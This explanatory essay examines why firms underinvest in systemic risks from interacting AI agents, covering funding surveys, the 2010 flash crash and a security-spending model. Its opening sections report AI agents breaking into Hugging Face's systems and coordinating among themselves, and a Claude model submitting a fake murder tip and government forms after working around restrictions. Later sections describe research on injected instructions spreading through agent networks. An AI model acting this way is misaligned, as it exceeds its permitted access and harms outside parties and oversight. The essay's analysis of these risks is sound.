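# Commercial incentives and the neglect of systemic AI risks

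## What is a systemic AI risk, and how does it differ from a threat to one firm?

A systemic risk is the risk of a loss that spreads across many parties or arises from their interactions, with no single firm clearly its cause. The term is most familiar from finance, where the usual examples are bank runs and market crashes. Systemic risk matters for artificial intelligence because companies now deploy large numbers of AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions, such as running code or making payments, with little step-by-step human direction. Agents with different owners interact through shared networks, tools and markets, forming an agent ecosystem. This ecosystem can fail in ways that no owner intended or would notice from its own records.

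(European Union law uses the same two words in another sense. In the EU's AI Act, "systemic risk" means risk from the most capable general-purpose AI models. One very capable model could pose a risk of that kind without ever meeting another agent.)

A firm-level threat is a danger that would mainly harm the firm that could prevent it, so that firm has an obvious reason to guard against it. A firm's reasons to guard against other dangers depend on who bears the loss. This section distinguishes three kinds of loss. Own loss is harm that the firm itself bears when its agent or its security fails, as when a retailer's purchasing agent orders ten thousand umbrellas instead of a hundred and the retailer pays for them. Traceable outside loss is harm to an outsider that investigators can trace to one firm. OpenAI caused such a loss in July 2026, when models it was testing broke into another company's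 systems. System-wide loss, the kind that systemic risk threatens, hurts many parties, and no one firm is clearly responsible for it. The standard precedent is the 2010 "flash crash" in the US stock market.

### Two incidents of 2026, each with one firm behind it

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Over a weekend in July 2026, an autonomous agent system broke into part of its infrastructure. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials that its services use. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets, but it still had to rebuild machines, replace credentials, bring in outside forensic specialists and notify law enforcement. Its staff pieced together more than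 17,000 recorded events from the attack and still could not tell which model had carried it out.

An OpenAI security alert flagged unusual activity on 19 July. The next day the company's investigators connected it to the Hugging Face intrusion, and on 21 July OpenAI disclosed its part, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In its first public statement, covered in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model. By late August it attributed most of the activity to a research model it had never meant to release.

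Hugging Face was the main victim, but an agent also took control of an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform. OpenAI also harmed itself. It described an outage of an internal service, agents with full administrator access to one of its research clusters, and delays to its most advanced training runs. These losses gave the company a selfish reason to tighten controls that also protect outsiders, but its interests and theirs will not always align so well.

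The word "traceable" deserves some care here. The victim had an unusually full record of the attack and could not name the source from it. Attribution took four more days, and it depended on OpenAI having monitoring that eventually caught the activity and on OpenAI being willing to say so. A firm with worse monitoring, or less candour, could have caused the same damage and left it looking like the work of persons unknown. (Who must pay for such damage in law is a separate question.)

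Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported a milder set of events on 9 October 2026. Its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by government agencies. In the best-known case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the job of inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages. It reached PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, which collects public tips about unsolved killings in Philadelphia, and filled out the form as though it might know something about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that the police learned of this only when Anthropic told them in October. They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026)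 reports that the authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to tell them.

Anthropic also disclosed that a model had submitted forms on another government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. The company attributed most of the reported behaviour to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given. The Philadelphia case caused almost no harm, but as with the Hugging Face intrusion, the outsider did not know where the trouble came from until the developer said so.

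Neither incident was a system-wide loss. In each, one company ran the models, the damage fell on a few identifiable parties, and that company could stop it by changing its own conduct. The Hugging Face case came closer to one than the Philadelphia case because the agents influenced each other. OpenAI found that agents that should have worked separately had shared discoveries, divided up labour and adopted goals from one another. But all the agents were OpenAI's. If they had belonged to a dozen firms, it would have been much harder to say whose failure it was.

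### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The programs behind the flash crash were crude compared with current AI agents. Researchers keep returning to the episode because those programs belonged to many different firms, acted faster than people could follow, and responded to one another through prices.

By 2:00 p.m. Eastern time that day, the Dow Jones index of large American companies had already lost 161 points, about 1.5 percent, amid worries over Greek finances and British elections, according to the SEC, the US stock market regulator. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it already held. Traders use E-minis to bet on the future performance of the stocks in the S&P 500 index (CNNMoney, 2010).

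The selling program aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how long the sale took, according to the official report quoted in Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues' *The Flash Crash*. It therefore sold faster when trading was heavier, even if the price was falling. If volume rose from 50,000 contracts a minute to 100,000, the target for the next minute rose from 4,500 to 9,000.

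At first the market absorbed the sales. Some of the buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell quickly and hold very little for long. Others were arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets. The arbitrageurs bought E-minis, which had become cheaper, and at the same moment sold the matching shares or funds that track the S&P 500. This ordinary trade spread the price fall from the futures market to the stock market.

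The high-frequency traders soon began passing contracts among themselves. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49 percent of all volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to the official figures in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Volume was very high, but there was almost no new demand. A rule that tracks only volume would treat this trading the same as trading driven by new demand.

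By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remained, less than 1 percent of the morning's level. At that point an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then climbed. Individual shares and funds took longer to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices 60 percent or more away from their 2:40 level, and many were orders from retail customers. By 3:08 most prices were roughly back where they had started. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) puts the market's loss at about $1 trillion in 15 minutes.

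Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a commissioner of the futures regulator, concluded that "there was no one culprit". One could fairly blame the mutual fund group, since its sale produced the largest daily change in any trader's E-mini position so far that year, and the official account begins with it. But Kirilenko and colleagues examined account-level trading records for the day of the crash and the three days before it, and found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading as prices fell. Over those four days, all the short-term intermediaries together, high-frequency or slower, never held a net position of more than 6,000 contracts, while a single seller was trying to sell 75,000 on the day of the crash. The most active firms were trading as they did every day, and their capacity to absorb selling was far too small for this order.

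That is a judgement, and someone who gives more weight to the trigger could disagree, but it seems the better reading. The crash needed a nervous market, a large sale under a volume rule, few buyers and a link between two markets, and these came from different parties. An engineer who checked any one firm's program the next morning could well have found it working as designed.

### How groups of AI agents fail

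Hammond and colleagues, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, classify failures of this sort for AI agents, excluding risks that would arise in much the same way with a single system. They distinguish three failure modes by the agents' goals and whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate. They also identify seven "risk factors", the mechanisms that bring failures about. Two of these, network effects and multi-agent security, bear most directly on firms that share infrastructure.

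Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but still get in each other's way. The researchers trained one language model on American driving rules, which have cars pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which have them pull to the left. When the two models shared a simulated road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training.

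Conflict here means a failure to cooperate between parties whose goals differ. It includes any outcome, such as a war, a lawsuit or overfishing, that the parties could have replaced with one that was better for at least one of them and worse for none. In GovSim, a 2024 benchmark by Piatti and colleagues, groups of language-model agents managed a shared lake, a common pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the best models kept the resource from collapsing only 54 percent of the time.

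Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants. German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing software widely in 2017, and economists later found that adoption had raised margins by 28 percent in markets with two competing stations. The programs probably learned not to undercut each other, which they can do without being told to collude and without exchanging messages.

Network effects arise as information, errors or instructions pass along a chain of agents. Hammond and colleagues had a model repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and after each rewrite they tested how many factual questions could still be answered from the text. Accuracy fell from about 96 percent to below 60 percent by the eighth rewrite. Network effects also include the risk that many agents share the same flaw. If thousands of agents run on a handful of models, a flaw in one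 model appears in all of its agents at once, however many firms own them.

Multi-agent security concerns attackers and the weaknesses that exist only because agents are connected. Gu and colleagues showed in 2024 that a single doctored image could spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents during their routine exchanges. The number of steps grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. For example, if each compromised agent passes the instructions to one more agent per round, the number of compromised agents doubles every round and reaches a million in about twenty rounds.

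This evidence is uneven. The petrol study used field data, but the driving and rewriting experiments were small and used models several generations older than those of late 2026. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to shrink as models get better at communicating and at predicting one another. They do not expect the same of conflict or collusion, because these problems come from incentives that more capable agents may pursue more effectively.

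The same researchers criticize developers for testing their systems in isolation, which misses these failures. Each of the two driving models would have passed a test in its own country. A check on a single rewrite of a news article would have found a loss of perhaps four or five percentage points, which an editor might accept. A pricing program tested against a fixed list of competitors' prices can't learn to collude, because no competitor responds to it. Perfect obedience to the user doesn't help either, because two agents that serve users with opposed interests can still end up in a ruinous contest.

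The natural remedy is to test agents together, but this is difficult. A developer usually doesn't have other firms' agents to test against and can't know which ones its own will meet. There are also many combinations to test, since a hundred agents form 4,950 pairs and even more groups of three. Simulation can help, but Hammond and colleagues warn of a trade-off between how realistic a simulation is and how much it costs to run. Single-agent tests still help somewhat with group failures, because an agent that reliably ignores instructions from unfamiliar sources will slow the spread of harmful instructions, but these tests can't show how the whole group will behave.

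### Three terms from economics

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people who did not take part in it. Hugging Face's clean-up was an externality of how OpenAI chose to run its tests. In the flash crash, the losses of retail customers who sold at absurdly low prices were an externality of trading rules they had never heard of. Unlike those customers, Hugging Face could find out who was responsible.

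A public good is something everyone can use once it exists, whether or not they paid for it. Published research is a common example, and a published method for testing how different firms' AI agents behave together would be another. A company that developed and published such a method would pay the whole cost, while its competitors could use it for free, so each company has some reason to wait for another to go first. Relying on protection or knowledge that others pay for is called free riding.

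## Is research on the risks of interacting agents underfunded?

Free riding gives each company a reason to leave research on interacting agents to others, but the world may still have enough of it, because governments, charities and universities could be paying for it. The answer also depends on what "underfunded" means. It can mean that little money goes to a subject, that the subject gets less than informed experts would give it, or that another dollar spent there would do more good than the same dollar spent elsewhere. A subject can be underfunded in one of these senses but not another. A landlocked country spends almost nothing on lighthouses, but no expert would have it spend more. Experts may also want more work on a subject even though another dollar would achieve very little this year, because the few people able to do the work already have all the grants they can use.

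The evidence that funders and companies spend little on research into the risks of interacting agents is fairly good, though patchy and partly old. Some evidence suggests that experts would choose to spend more. There is hardly any evidence about the value of an additional dollar, and it comes mainly from one survey question, which six or seven people answered for each relevant topic.

### What the companies publish

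In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found 80 technical safety papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024, and put each into the category that fitted it best. Thirty-one papers, or 39 percent, were on human feedback, meaning better ways to train a model on people's judgements of its answers. Nineteen were on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a model reasons by examining its internal numbers. None were on multi-agent safety, the study of risks that arise when AI systems interact.

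That count stops in mid-2024, before companies had deployed agents on anything like the present scale. Zero is too low even for the period it covers, as Delaney and colleagues admit. The count included a paper if it appeared on a company's website, or if its first author listed the company as an affiliation and its title contained one of a list of safety terms. DeepMind had helped to develop Melting Pot, a set of scenarios for testing whether agents cooperate, and had a team for game theory and multi-agent research. The search missed this work because of its titles, or because the first author worked elsewhere. It also could not find unpublished research. Senior figures at Anthropic and Google DeepMind sat on the board of the Cooperative AI Foundation, so the leaders of these companies probably cared more about the subject than their publication lists suggest.

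The companies seem to have published some work on how agents interact, but very little that treated the interaction as a safety problem. The absence of papers in a category doesn't necessarily show neglect. There were also no papers on "control", which covers methods for keeping a model from doing damage even if it is inclined to act against its developer's wishes. The idea was new at the time, and Google DeepMind had endorsed it within a year, according to *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025).

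Delaney and colleagues expected company research on control to grow if outsiders showed that it worked. They were less hopeful about multi-agent safety, and their reasons matter more today than their count of papers. They asked how much each kind of safety research helps a company's reputation, its readiness for regulation and the usefulness of its products. Human feedback does well on these measures because it makes a chatbot both less likely to embarrass its maker and more helpful, so the company would want it even if safety were no concern.

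Concern for reputation gives companies less reason to work on multi-agent safety than on the safety of single systems. When one system fails, everybody can see whose it was, but when several fail together, it may not be obvious whom to blame. The same uncertainty makes it hard for lawmakers to write an effective rule, so companies have little reason to prepare for one. However, customers will want agents that deal well with other agents, which gives companies a commercial reason to work on the problem.

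The incentive to make agents useful addresses only part of the problem. A company that sells a purchasing agent will work hard to stop other agents from cheating its agent, because its customers would lose money and leave. It has much less reason to find out what happens when ten thousand purchasing agents react to the same rumour of a shortage. Some group failures are also profitable for the firms involved. The German petrol stations whose software learned not to undercut each other had no commercial reason to pay for research into preventing this.

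Companies do have good reason to study groups of agents that they run themselves. OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion, which found that its agents had worked together, was multi-agent research of a sort, and the company paid for it because its own systems had suffered. Agents with different owners are harder to study, quite apart from who would benefit. Delaney and colleagues point out that rival developers might have to test their systems together, which could raise antitrust concerns, expose trade secrets and cost a lot of staff time. (They add that the law allows companies to cooperate in some cases that serve the public, such as setting standards.)

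Their analysis leaves out the values of the people who run and staff these companies, which could make the companies more or less likely to do this research. They also say that a funder could not decide where to give from their paper alone. A funder would also need to know how promising the research is, whether it might do harm, and which institutions could do it well. The count is therefore evidence of how much work companies do, but it gives little indication of what another dollar would achieve.

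### Universities have gaps too

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) made a larger and more recent count in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. They used a language model to help identify 1,178 papers about safety or reliability, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities. They then searched titles and abstracts for terms related to high-stakes uses of deployed AI, such as medicine and finance, or to problems such as misinformation and copyright violations. Only 4 percent of the companies' papers dealt with these topics.

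Their list did not include interaction between agents, so the figure does not update the zero from 2024. It is relevant to the wider claim that companies study their models in the laboratory but neglect what happens once customers start using them. Strauss and colleagues attribute this largely to commercial incentives, since a company has little to gain from publishing research that could hurt sales or attract regulators.

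But the universities' figure was 6 percent, and university researchers don't sell AI models. If profit explained the whole pattern, their figure should be quite different, so there must be another cause as well.

Limited access to company data is probably part of the answer. Companies hold the incident reports and the logs of what users ask and what models do, and outsiders see very little of either. A professor who wants to know how often a chatbot gives harmful financial advice may have no way to find out. Academic careers matter too. Delaney and colleagues suggest that interpretability suits universities because researchers can do it without the largest models and can readily publish the results. Prestige may also contribute. In data from Strauss and colleagues, the five companies' papers on generative AI drew about 120,000 citations, compared with about 79,000 for the six universities,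 although the universities published more. O'Brien and colleagues worry that newcomers and funders will follow the most visible laboratories and the prevailing approach.

All this probably applies even more to interacting agents. A company's logs show only its own agents' side of each exchange. If agents from twelve firms interact, there may be no full record anywhere, and a company that opened its files to researchers could give them only part of it. If so, grants to universities will not close the gap unless they also pay for realistic test environments or for ways to combine records from several firms.

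### What experts think of the subject

O'Brien and colleagues tried to find out which kinds of technical research experts consider most worth funding. Their survey, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (the think tank behind the 2024 count), divided the field into 105 topics. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 rated at least one topic between December 2024 and March 2025.

Respondents rated statements on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The statement for importance was that solving the topic's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. The statement for tractability was that about $10 million of additional money over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiply the two average ratings to get a score they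 call "promise", which has a maximum of 25.

Multi-agent topics ranked highly. Metrics and evaluations for groups of agents came seventh with a score of 18.35, averaging 4.43 for importance and 4.14 for tractability. Multi-agent security came eighth. Safety and emergent behaviour in multi-agent interactions came eleventh, with high importance but a tractability of only 3.86. O'Brien and colleagues meant their top list to include only topics that averaged at least 4 on both scales, so this one seems to have been included by mistake. The top topic, how new abilities emerge as models grow, scored 21.25.

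Only six or seven experts rated each of these three topics, and just three or four rated the top-ranked topic, so a single answer can change the ranking considerably. If one of the seven who rated the importance of multi-agent security had answered "neutral" instead of "strongly agree", its average would have dropped from 4.57 to 4.29 and its rank from eighth to about fourteenth. Respondents also chose which topics to rate, and people tend to choose their own fields. This bias should affect every topic to some extent, so it distorts the ranking less than the absolute scores, but nobody knows whether it affects all topics equally.

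The pattern across topics is somewhat better evidence. Every multi-agent topic ranked in the top 30, which was true of only one other category. Because 29 of the 105 topics had too few ratings to rank, this was the top 30 of 76, which is less striking but still respectable. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that funders pay for multi-agent test environments within two years, and they describe the work as underfunded relative to the risk.

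A much larger panel was less concerned about multi-agent risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and may change their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts considered 24 risks. They judged the five most severe to be dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. Multi-agent risks were also outside the top five when each expert could name three risks of greatest concern. A lack of expertise does not explain these results, since 109 members of the panel claimed expertise in multi-agent risks, more than claimed it for weapons and cyberattacks.

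The panel put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 above 5 percent for every one of the 24 risks, including those outside the top five, even if companies and governments took practical, affordable precautions. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or a loss above $100 billion. The flash crash would be hard to place on that scale, because a far larger sum disappeared but mostly came back the same afternoon. The percentages are average estimates from people who work on AI risk, and Saeri and colleagues warn that such specialists may be more worried than others and worse calibrated than practised forecasters. The order of the risks is therefore more useful here than the percentages.

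The two surveys conflict less than they seem to. Saeri and colleagues asked how severe each risk was, not how easily it could be reduced. O'Brien and colleagues asked about technical research, so large social dangers such as concentration of power were outside their survey's scope. A risk that ranks in the middle for severity can still be a good subject for research if the research is cheap and few people are doing it.

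The panel's written comments suggest another reason for caution about the ranking. One expert called multi-agent systems a catalyst for other risks more than a risk of their own. If a network of agents spreads a fraud or carries out a cyberattack, a survey that lists fraud and cyberattacks separately will count much of the damage under those categories, and the ranking would understate what interaction contributes. But the same expert concluded that better transparency and proper controls on deployed systems, which people want for other reasons, would deal with much of the problem. This weakens the case for a separate research budget. These measures seem likely to help against an attack that spreads through careless agents, but not in a case like the flash crash, where each program could have passed inspection.

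The surveys suggest that experts who know the subject think it deserves money, and that a broader panel takes the danger seriously but doesn't rank it first. They don't directly test whether spending falls short of what experts would choose, because neither group of researchers asked experts to divide a budget.

### Who would suffer and who should act

Saeri and colleagues also asked who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for addressing it, and the answers are relevant to why spending might be too low. The panel rated AI users and members of the public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks. It rated general-purpose developers, the companies that make the large models, as moderately to highly vulnerable, but mainly through lawsuits, lost reputation and regulation. Yet it gave these developers, along with governments, regulators and standards bodies, the greatest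 responsibility for addressing nearly every risk. It assigned little responsibility to the public, who have the least power to change anything.

It is normal for the people most at risk from a technology to be different from those responsible for making it safe. A faulty wing endangers airline passengers more than the engineer who designed it, but passengers aren't expected to inspect wings. Saeri and colleagues observe that aviation and other dangerous industries address this mismatch with mandatory standards, enforcement and liability, and that comparable arrangements for AI are new or missing. Without them, a developer that slows down to make its systems safer bears the cost itself, while most of the benefit goes to others.

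The experts also found it harder to agree on who should act on the risks of interacting agents. Saeri and colleagues single out the firms that provide computing power, cloud services or data. Whether these firms should be held responsible for multi-agent risks depends on how much weight one gives to distant causes, and more data will not settle that. One panellist held them highly responsible because so many of the agents' requests pass through their networks and they could require authentication. But the panel rated these firms as only minimally vulnerable to most risks. If the panellist is right, some of the firms best placed to monitor traffic between agents have little to lose when it goes wrong.

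### The money

On 11 June 2026 a group of funders opened a call for research proposals on this subject, worth up to $10 million in all. According to Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), the company joined with the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and ARIA, a British government agency for ambitious research. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, also supported the call.

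The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* offers grants of up to $300,000 for smaller projects and $300,000 to $1 million for larger ones, over one or two years. The total funding would cover ten projects at $1 million each, or about 33 at $300,000 each. Companies may take part but may not lead a project. Under a test called "philanthropic fit", reviewers consider whether a failure of markets, coordination or incentives makes commercial interests unlikely to solve the problem. The funders say they expect market forces to address some of the dangers but not others.

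This grant rule reflects a belief, held by funders who know the field, that research on the risks of interacting agents is neglected. It is not independent evidence of neglect, because the funders themselves wrote the three papers they name as inspiration for the call, including the Cooperative AI Foundation's report on multi-agent risks. Google DeepMind's part in the call is also some evidence against the claim that companies won't pay for this research, since the company has agents to sell and is helping to fund work that its competitors can use.

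Applications closed on 8 August 2026, and the funders planned to announce their decisions in the autumn. As of September, Schmidt Sciences had listed no recipients alongside the call.

The AI Safety Fund, which AI developers and philanthropies set up in late 2023, has over $10 million for safety research on the most capable models, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Whether that is a lot depends on what it is compared with. O'Brien and colleagues give figures for Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker. Delaney and colleagues mention ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which seeks mathematical guarantees that a system will stay below a set level of risk.

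| Source of money | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 call | Up to $10 million | Research on interacting agents with different owners |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million | Safety research on the most capable models |
| Open Philanthropy grants | $25 million | Tests of how agents perform on consequential real-world tasks |
| Open Philanthropy's 2025 request for proposals | $40 million | 21 topics in technical safety research |
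| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | £59 million | AI with mathematical guarantees of safety |

By these standards, research on interacting agents is not short of money. Forty million dollars over 21 topics is about $1.9 million each, so a $10 million call for one topic is generous. But it is only one call, and although a research group can hire a doctoral student on a two-year grant, it can't plan much beyond that. The sum is also small if the funders are right in forecasting that millions of agents from different organisations will deal with one another.

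Another ARIA programme, Scaling Trust, mainly aims to let agents make secure contracts with one another without a go-between. Some of that work will make agents safer, but some will only let them do more, so its whole budget shouldn't be counted as safety research. Adding that budget to the total could also count the same money twice, because ARIA is one of the funders of the June call.

Comparison with investment in AI security companies is more misleading. An investor who puts $50 million into a security start-up buys a share of future profits, and the start-up will spend part of the money on sales and advertising. What it develops will mostly protect paying customers. A grant from the June call pays for findings that others can build on, and the funder expects no return. Even if investors put a hundred times as much into security companies as charities put into multi-agent research, the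 ratio would show where people expect to earn money, not how much either kind of work reduces harm or that the charities spent too little.

Totals of this kind exclude companies' internal spending, which outsiders can't see. That spending could be large for agents that work together inside one firm. It is probably modest for agents from different firms, given the incentives described above, but nobody has published the accounts needed to check this.

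### What another dollar might buy

The tractability question in O'Brien and colleagues' survey is the closest to the claim about the next dollar, because it was about additional money. But an expert might agree that "significant, measurable progress" was possible whether they expected to solve a fiftieth of the problem or half of it. The importance question was about the benefit of solving the whole problem. Multiplying the two scores therefore doesn't give the harm prevented per dollar, and a topic that ranks seventh on "promise" could rank first or fortieth on that measure.

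Other considerations favour spending soon. Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* identifies the lack of realistic, reproducible test environments as the main obstacle to experiments. If that's correct, the first good environment will make every later study cheaper and easier to compare, so funding it will achieve more than funding one of those later studies. Companies are also quickly adopting shared protocols for communication between agents, whose designers have put usefulness ahead of security. Once thousands of firms depend on a protocol, replacing it becomes very hard, so finding a flaw now is worth more than finding it in five years.

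Schmidt Sciences also invites work on tools that trace a failure in a group back to particular agents, or to the point where one agent passed a task to another. Delaney and colleagues thought companies would neglect multi-agent safety largely because nobody could tell whom to blame. With better tracing, some system-wide losses could be linked to the companies that imposed them on others, and those companies would have more reason to pay for prevention themselves. Tracing wouldn't help in a case like the flash crash, where there were excellent records but no single culprit.

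Money may not be the main constraint, however. O'Brien and colleagues list a shortage of skilled researchers as an obstacle across the field, and a sudden increase in grants can draw the same people away from other useful work. Four of the six topics that ranked above the multi-agent ones concern tests for dangerous abilities in AI models, and a fifth concerns monitoring what agents do. Nine experts rated the monitoring topic, and it scored higher on both scales than any multi-agent topic. Funding it might also protect against group failures, since someone has to notice that agents are misbehaving before anyone can ask whether they are doing it together.

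A grant also achieves little if it pays for something a company would soon have done for its own reasons. A vendor would probably pay to test how its negotiating agent performs against the most popular agents it could face, because the results would improve its product. A study of speed limits for a whole population of agents has no obvious customer, because nobody runs the agent ecosystem. In the flash crash, by contrast, the exchange could halt E-mini trading because it ran the market. The philanthropic fit test is supposed to distinguish between these two kinds of project, but applicants have every reason to say the market would never fund their work, so the test's accuracy depends a good deal on the reviewers.

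The June call will provide some evidence. O'Brien and colleagues asked about an investment of roughly $10 million over two years in each topic. The call is similar, but it spreads the money over several topics. Decisions are due in autumn 2026 and projects last one to two years, so most results should arrive in late 2027 and 2028.

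## Why would a firm spend too little on risks that fall on others?

The funders of the June 2026 call expect commercial interests to leave some of the dangers from interacting agents alone. Economists had reasons to expect this long before AI agents existed, because ordinary computer security has the same trouble. In 2001 the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, argued that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. Problems are likely wherever the party who could protect a system is not the party who suffers when it fails. (Many people date security economics from that paper, as Anderson recalled in a later history of the field, *Security Economics*.)

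Anderson's first example was fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless, and fraud became widespread. American banks suffered much less fraud, although they spent less on security than the European banks.

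A comparison of four countries can't settle much, since their banks differed in other ways too. But the European banks had larger security budgets and their customers were worse off, so the size of a firm's security budget is a poor guide to how well it protects other people. Below, "too little" means too little of the protection that would help outsiders.

In Anderson's second example, no single party was to blame. In early 2000, attackers took over large numbers of computers and used them to flood well-known websites with traffic. The economist Hal Varian pointed out that a computer's owner might happily pay $100 for software to protect the machine, but would be unlikely to pay even $1 to stop attackers from using it against Amazon or Microsoft. According to *Information Security Economics*, Camp and Wolfram had compared the problem to air pollution, since a person who connects an insecure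 computer to the internet, like a person who burns coal, doesn't bear the full cost. They proposed tradable vulnerability credits, modeled on carbon credits.

Unlike in the $1 example, a firm usually bears some of the loss itself. OpenAI's agents left Hugging Face with a large clean-up, but they also disrupted OpenAI's own training runs. To work out how much protection such a firm would buy, it helps to start with a firm that bears the whole loss.

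### The Gordon–Loeb model

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published the standard model of how much a firm spends on security in 2002. In the model, a firm owns something that attackers might breach. A breach would cost the firm L, and with no further spending the chance of a breach is v, so the expected loss is vL. If the firm spends z on security, the chance falls to S(z,v). The firm picks the z that minimizes its spending plus its remaining expected loss, z + L·S(z,v).

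Gordon and Loeb assume that spending always reduces S, that each extra dollar reduces it less than the one before, and that enough spending brings it close to zero. For two families of curves that meet these conditions, they found that the best level of spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss. A firm that expects to lose $1 million should therefore spend at most about $368,000 to prevent it.

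The 1/e limit is easiest to derive when each extra dollar cuts the remaining risk by the same proportion. Suppose a breach would cost the firm L, and spending z on protection lowers its probability from v to v·e^(−az), where a measures how strong the protection is. The firm should stop spending when another dollar would reduce the expected loss by exactly one dollar, which happens when the remaining expected loss is 1/a. Reaching that point costs ln(avL)/a. As a share of the original expected loss, vL, this is ln(x)/x, where x = avL, and ln(x)/x is never greater than 1/e. The share is largest for protection of intermediate strength, because weak protection isn't worth buying and strong protection removes most of the risk for little money.

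The 37 percent limit depends on the curve. Willemson found curves that meet Gordon and Loeb's original conditions but put the best spending close to half the expected loss, according to *Assessing the ROI of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025). The best amount can also be far below the limit, or zero. The model covers one firm deciding once, with a fixed threat and a fixed loss. Later work, such as *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025), adapts it to attacks that come in bursts.

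So far the model has included only the firm's own losses. In 2015 Gordon and Loeb, with William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou, added the losses that outsiders suffer. For society, the ceiling on spending then becomes 37 percent of the total expected loss, including the outsiders' share. The firm's own calculation doesn't change, because it leaves out the outsiders' losses.

### A worked example

Suppose a firm's agents have a 10 percent chance of causing a serious failure this year if the firm spends nothing on preventing it. Spending z reduces the chance to 10% ÷ (1 + z/$100,000). The first $100,000 halves the risk to 5 percent, and another $200,000 halves it again. A failure would cost the firm $10 million and outsiders $90 million. The numbers are invented, but the formula belongs to one of Gordon and Loeb's two families of curves.

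With no spending, the firm's own expected loss is 10 percent of $10 million, or $1 million. It will want to minimise

z + $1,000,000 ÷ (1 + z/$100,000).

An extra dollar of spending reduces the second term by 10 ÷ (1 + z/$100,000)² dollars. The firm should stop spending when that saving falls to one dollar, which happens when (1 + z/$100,000)² = 10. The square root of 10 is about 3.162, so z is about $216,000.

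With no spending, society's expected loss is 10 percent of $100 million, or $10 million. At every level of spending, an extra dollar saves society ten times as much as it saves the firm, so the condition becomes (1 + z/$100,000)² = 100, which gives z = $900,000.

| | Firm's best choice | Society's best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | $216,000 | $900,000 |
| Chance of failure | 3.16% | 1% |
| Firm's expected loss | $316,000 | $100,000 |
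| Outsiders' expected loss | $2,846,000 | $900,000 |
| Total cost | $3.38 million | $1.9 million |

At the point where the firm stops, one more dollar would save the firm one dollar and outsiders nine dollars. Its managers needn't be ignorant or reckless to stop there. The US Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) calls this kind of underinvestment "rational". The label fits because spending the full $900,000 would leave the firm about $468,000 worse off on average.

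The shortfall depends heavily on how much of the loss the firm bears. If the total loss is still $100 million but the firm bears half, it will spend about $607,000 on protection. The total cost is then $2.02 million, not far above the lowest possible total of $1.9 million, so a firm can do fairly well without bearing the whole loss. If the firm bears only $1 million, it will spend nothing, because even the first dollar of protection saves it no more than a dollar. The total cost is then $10 million.

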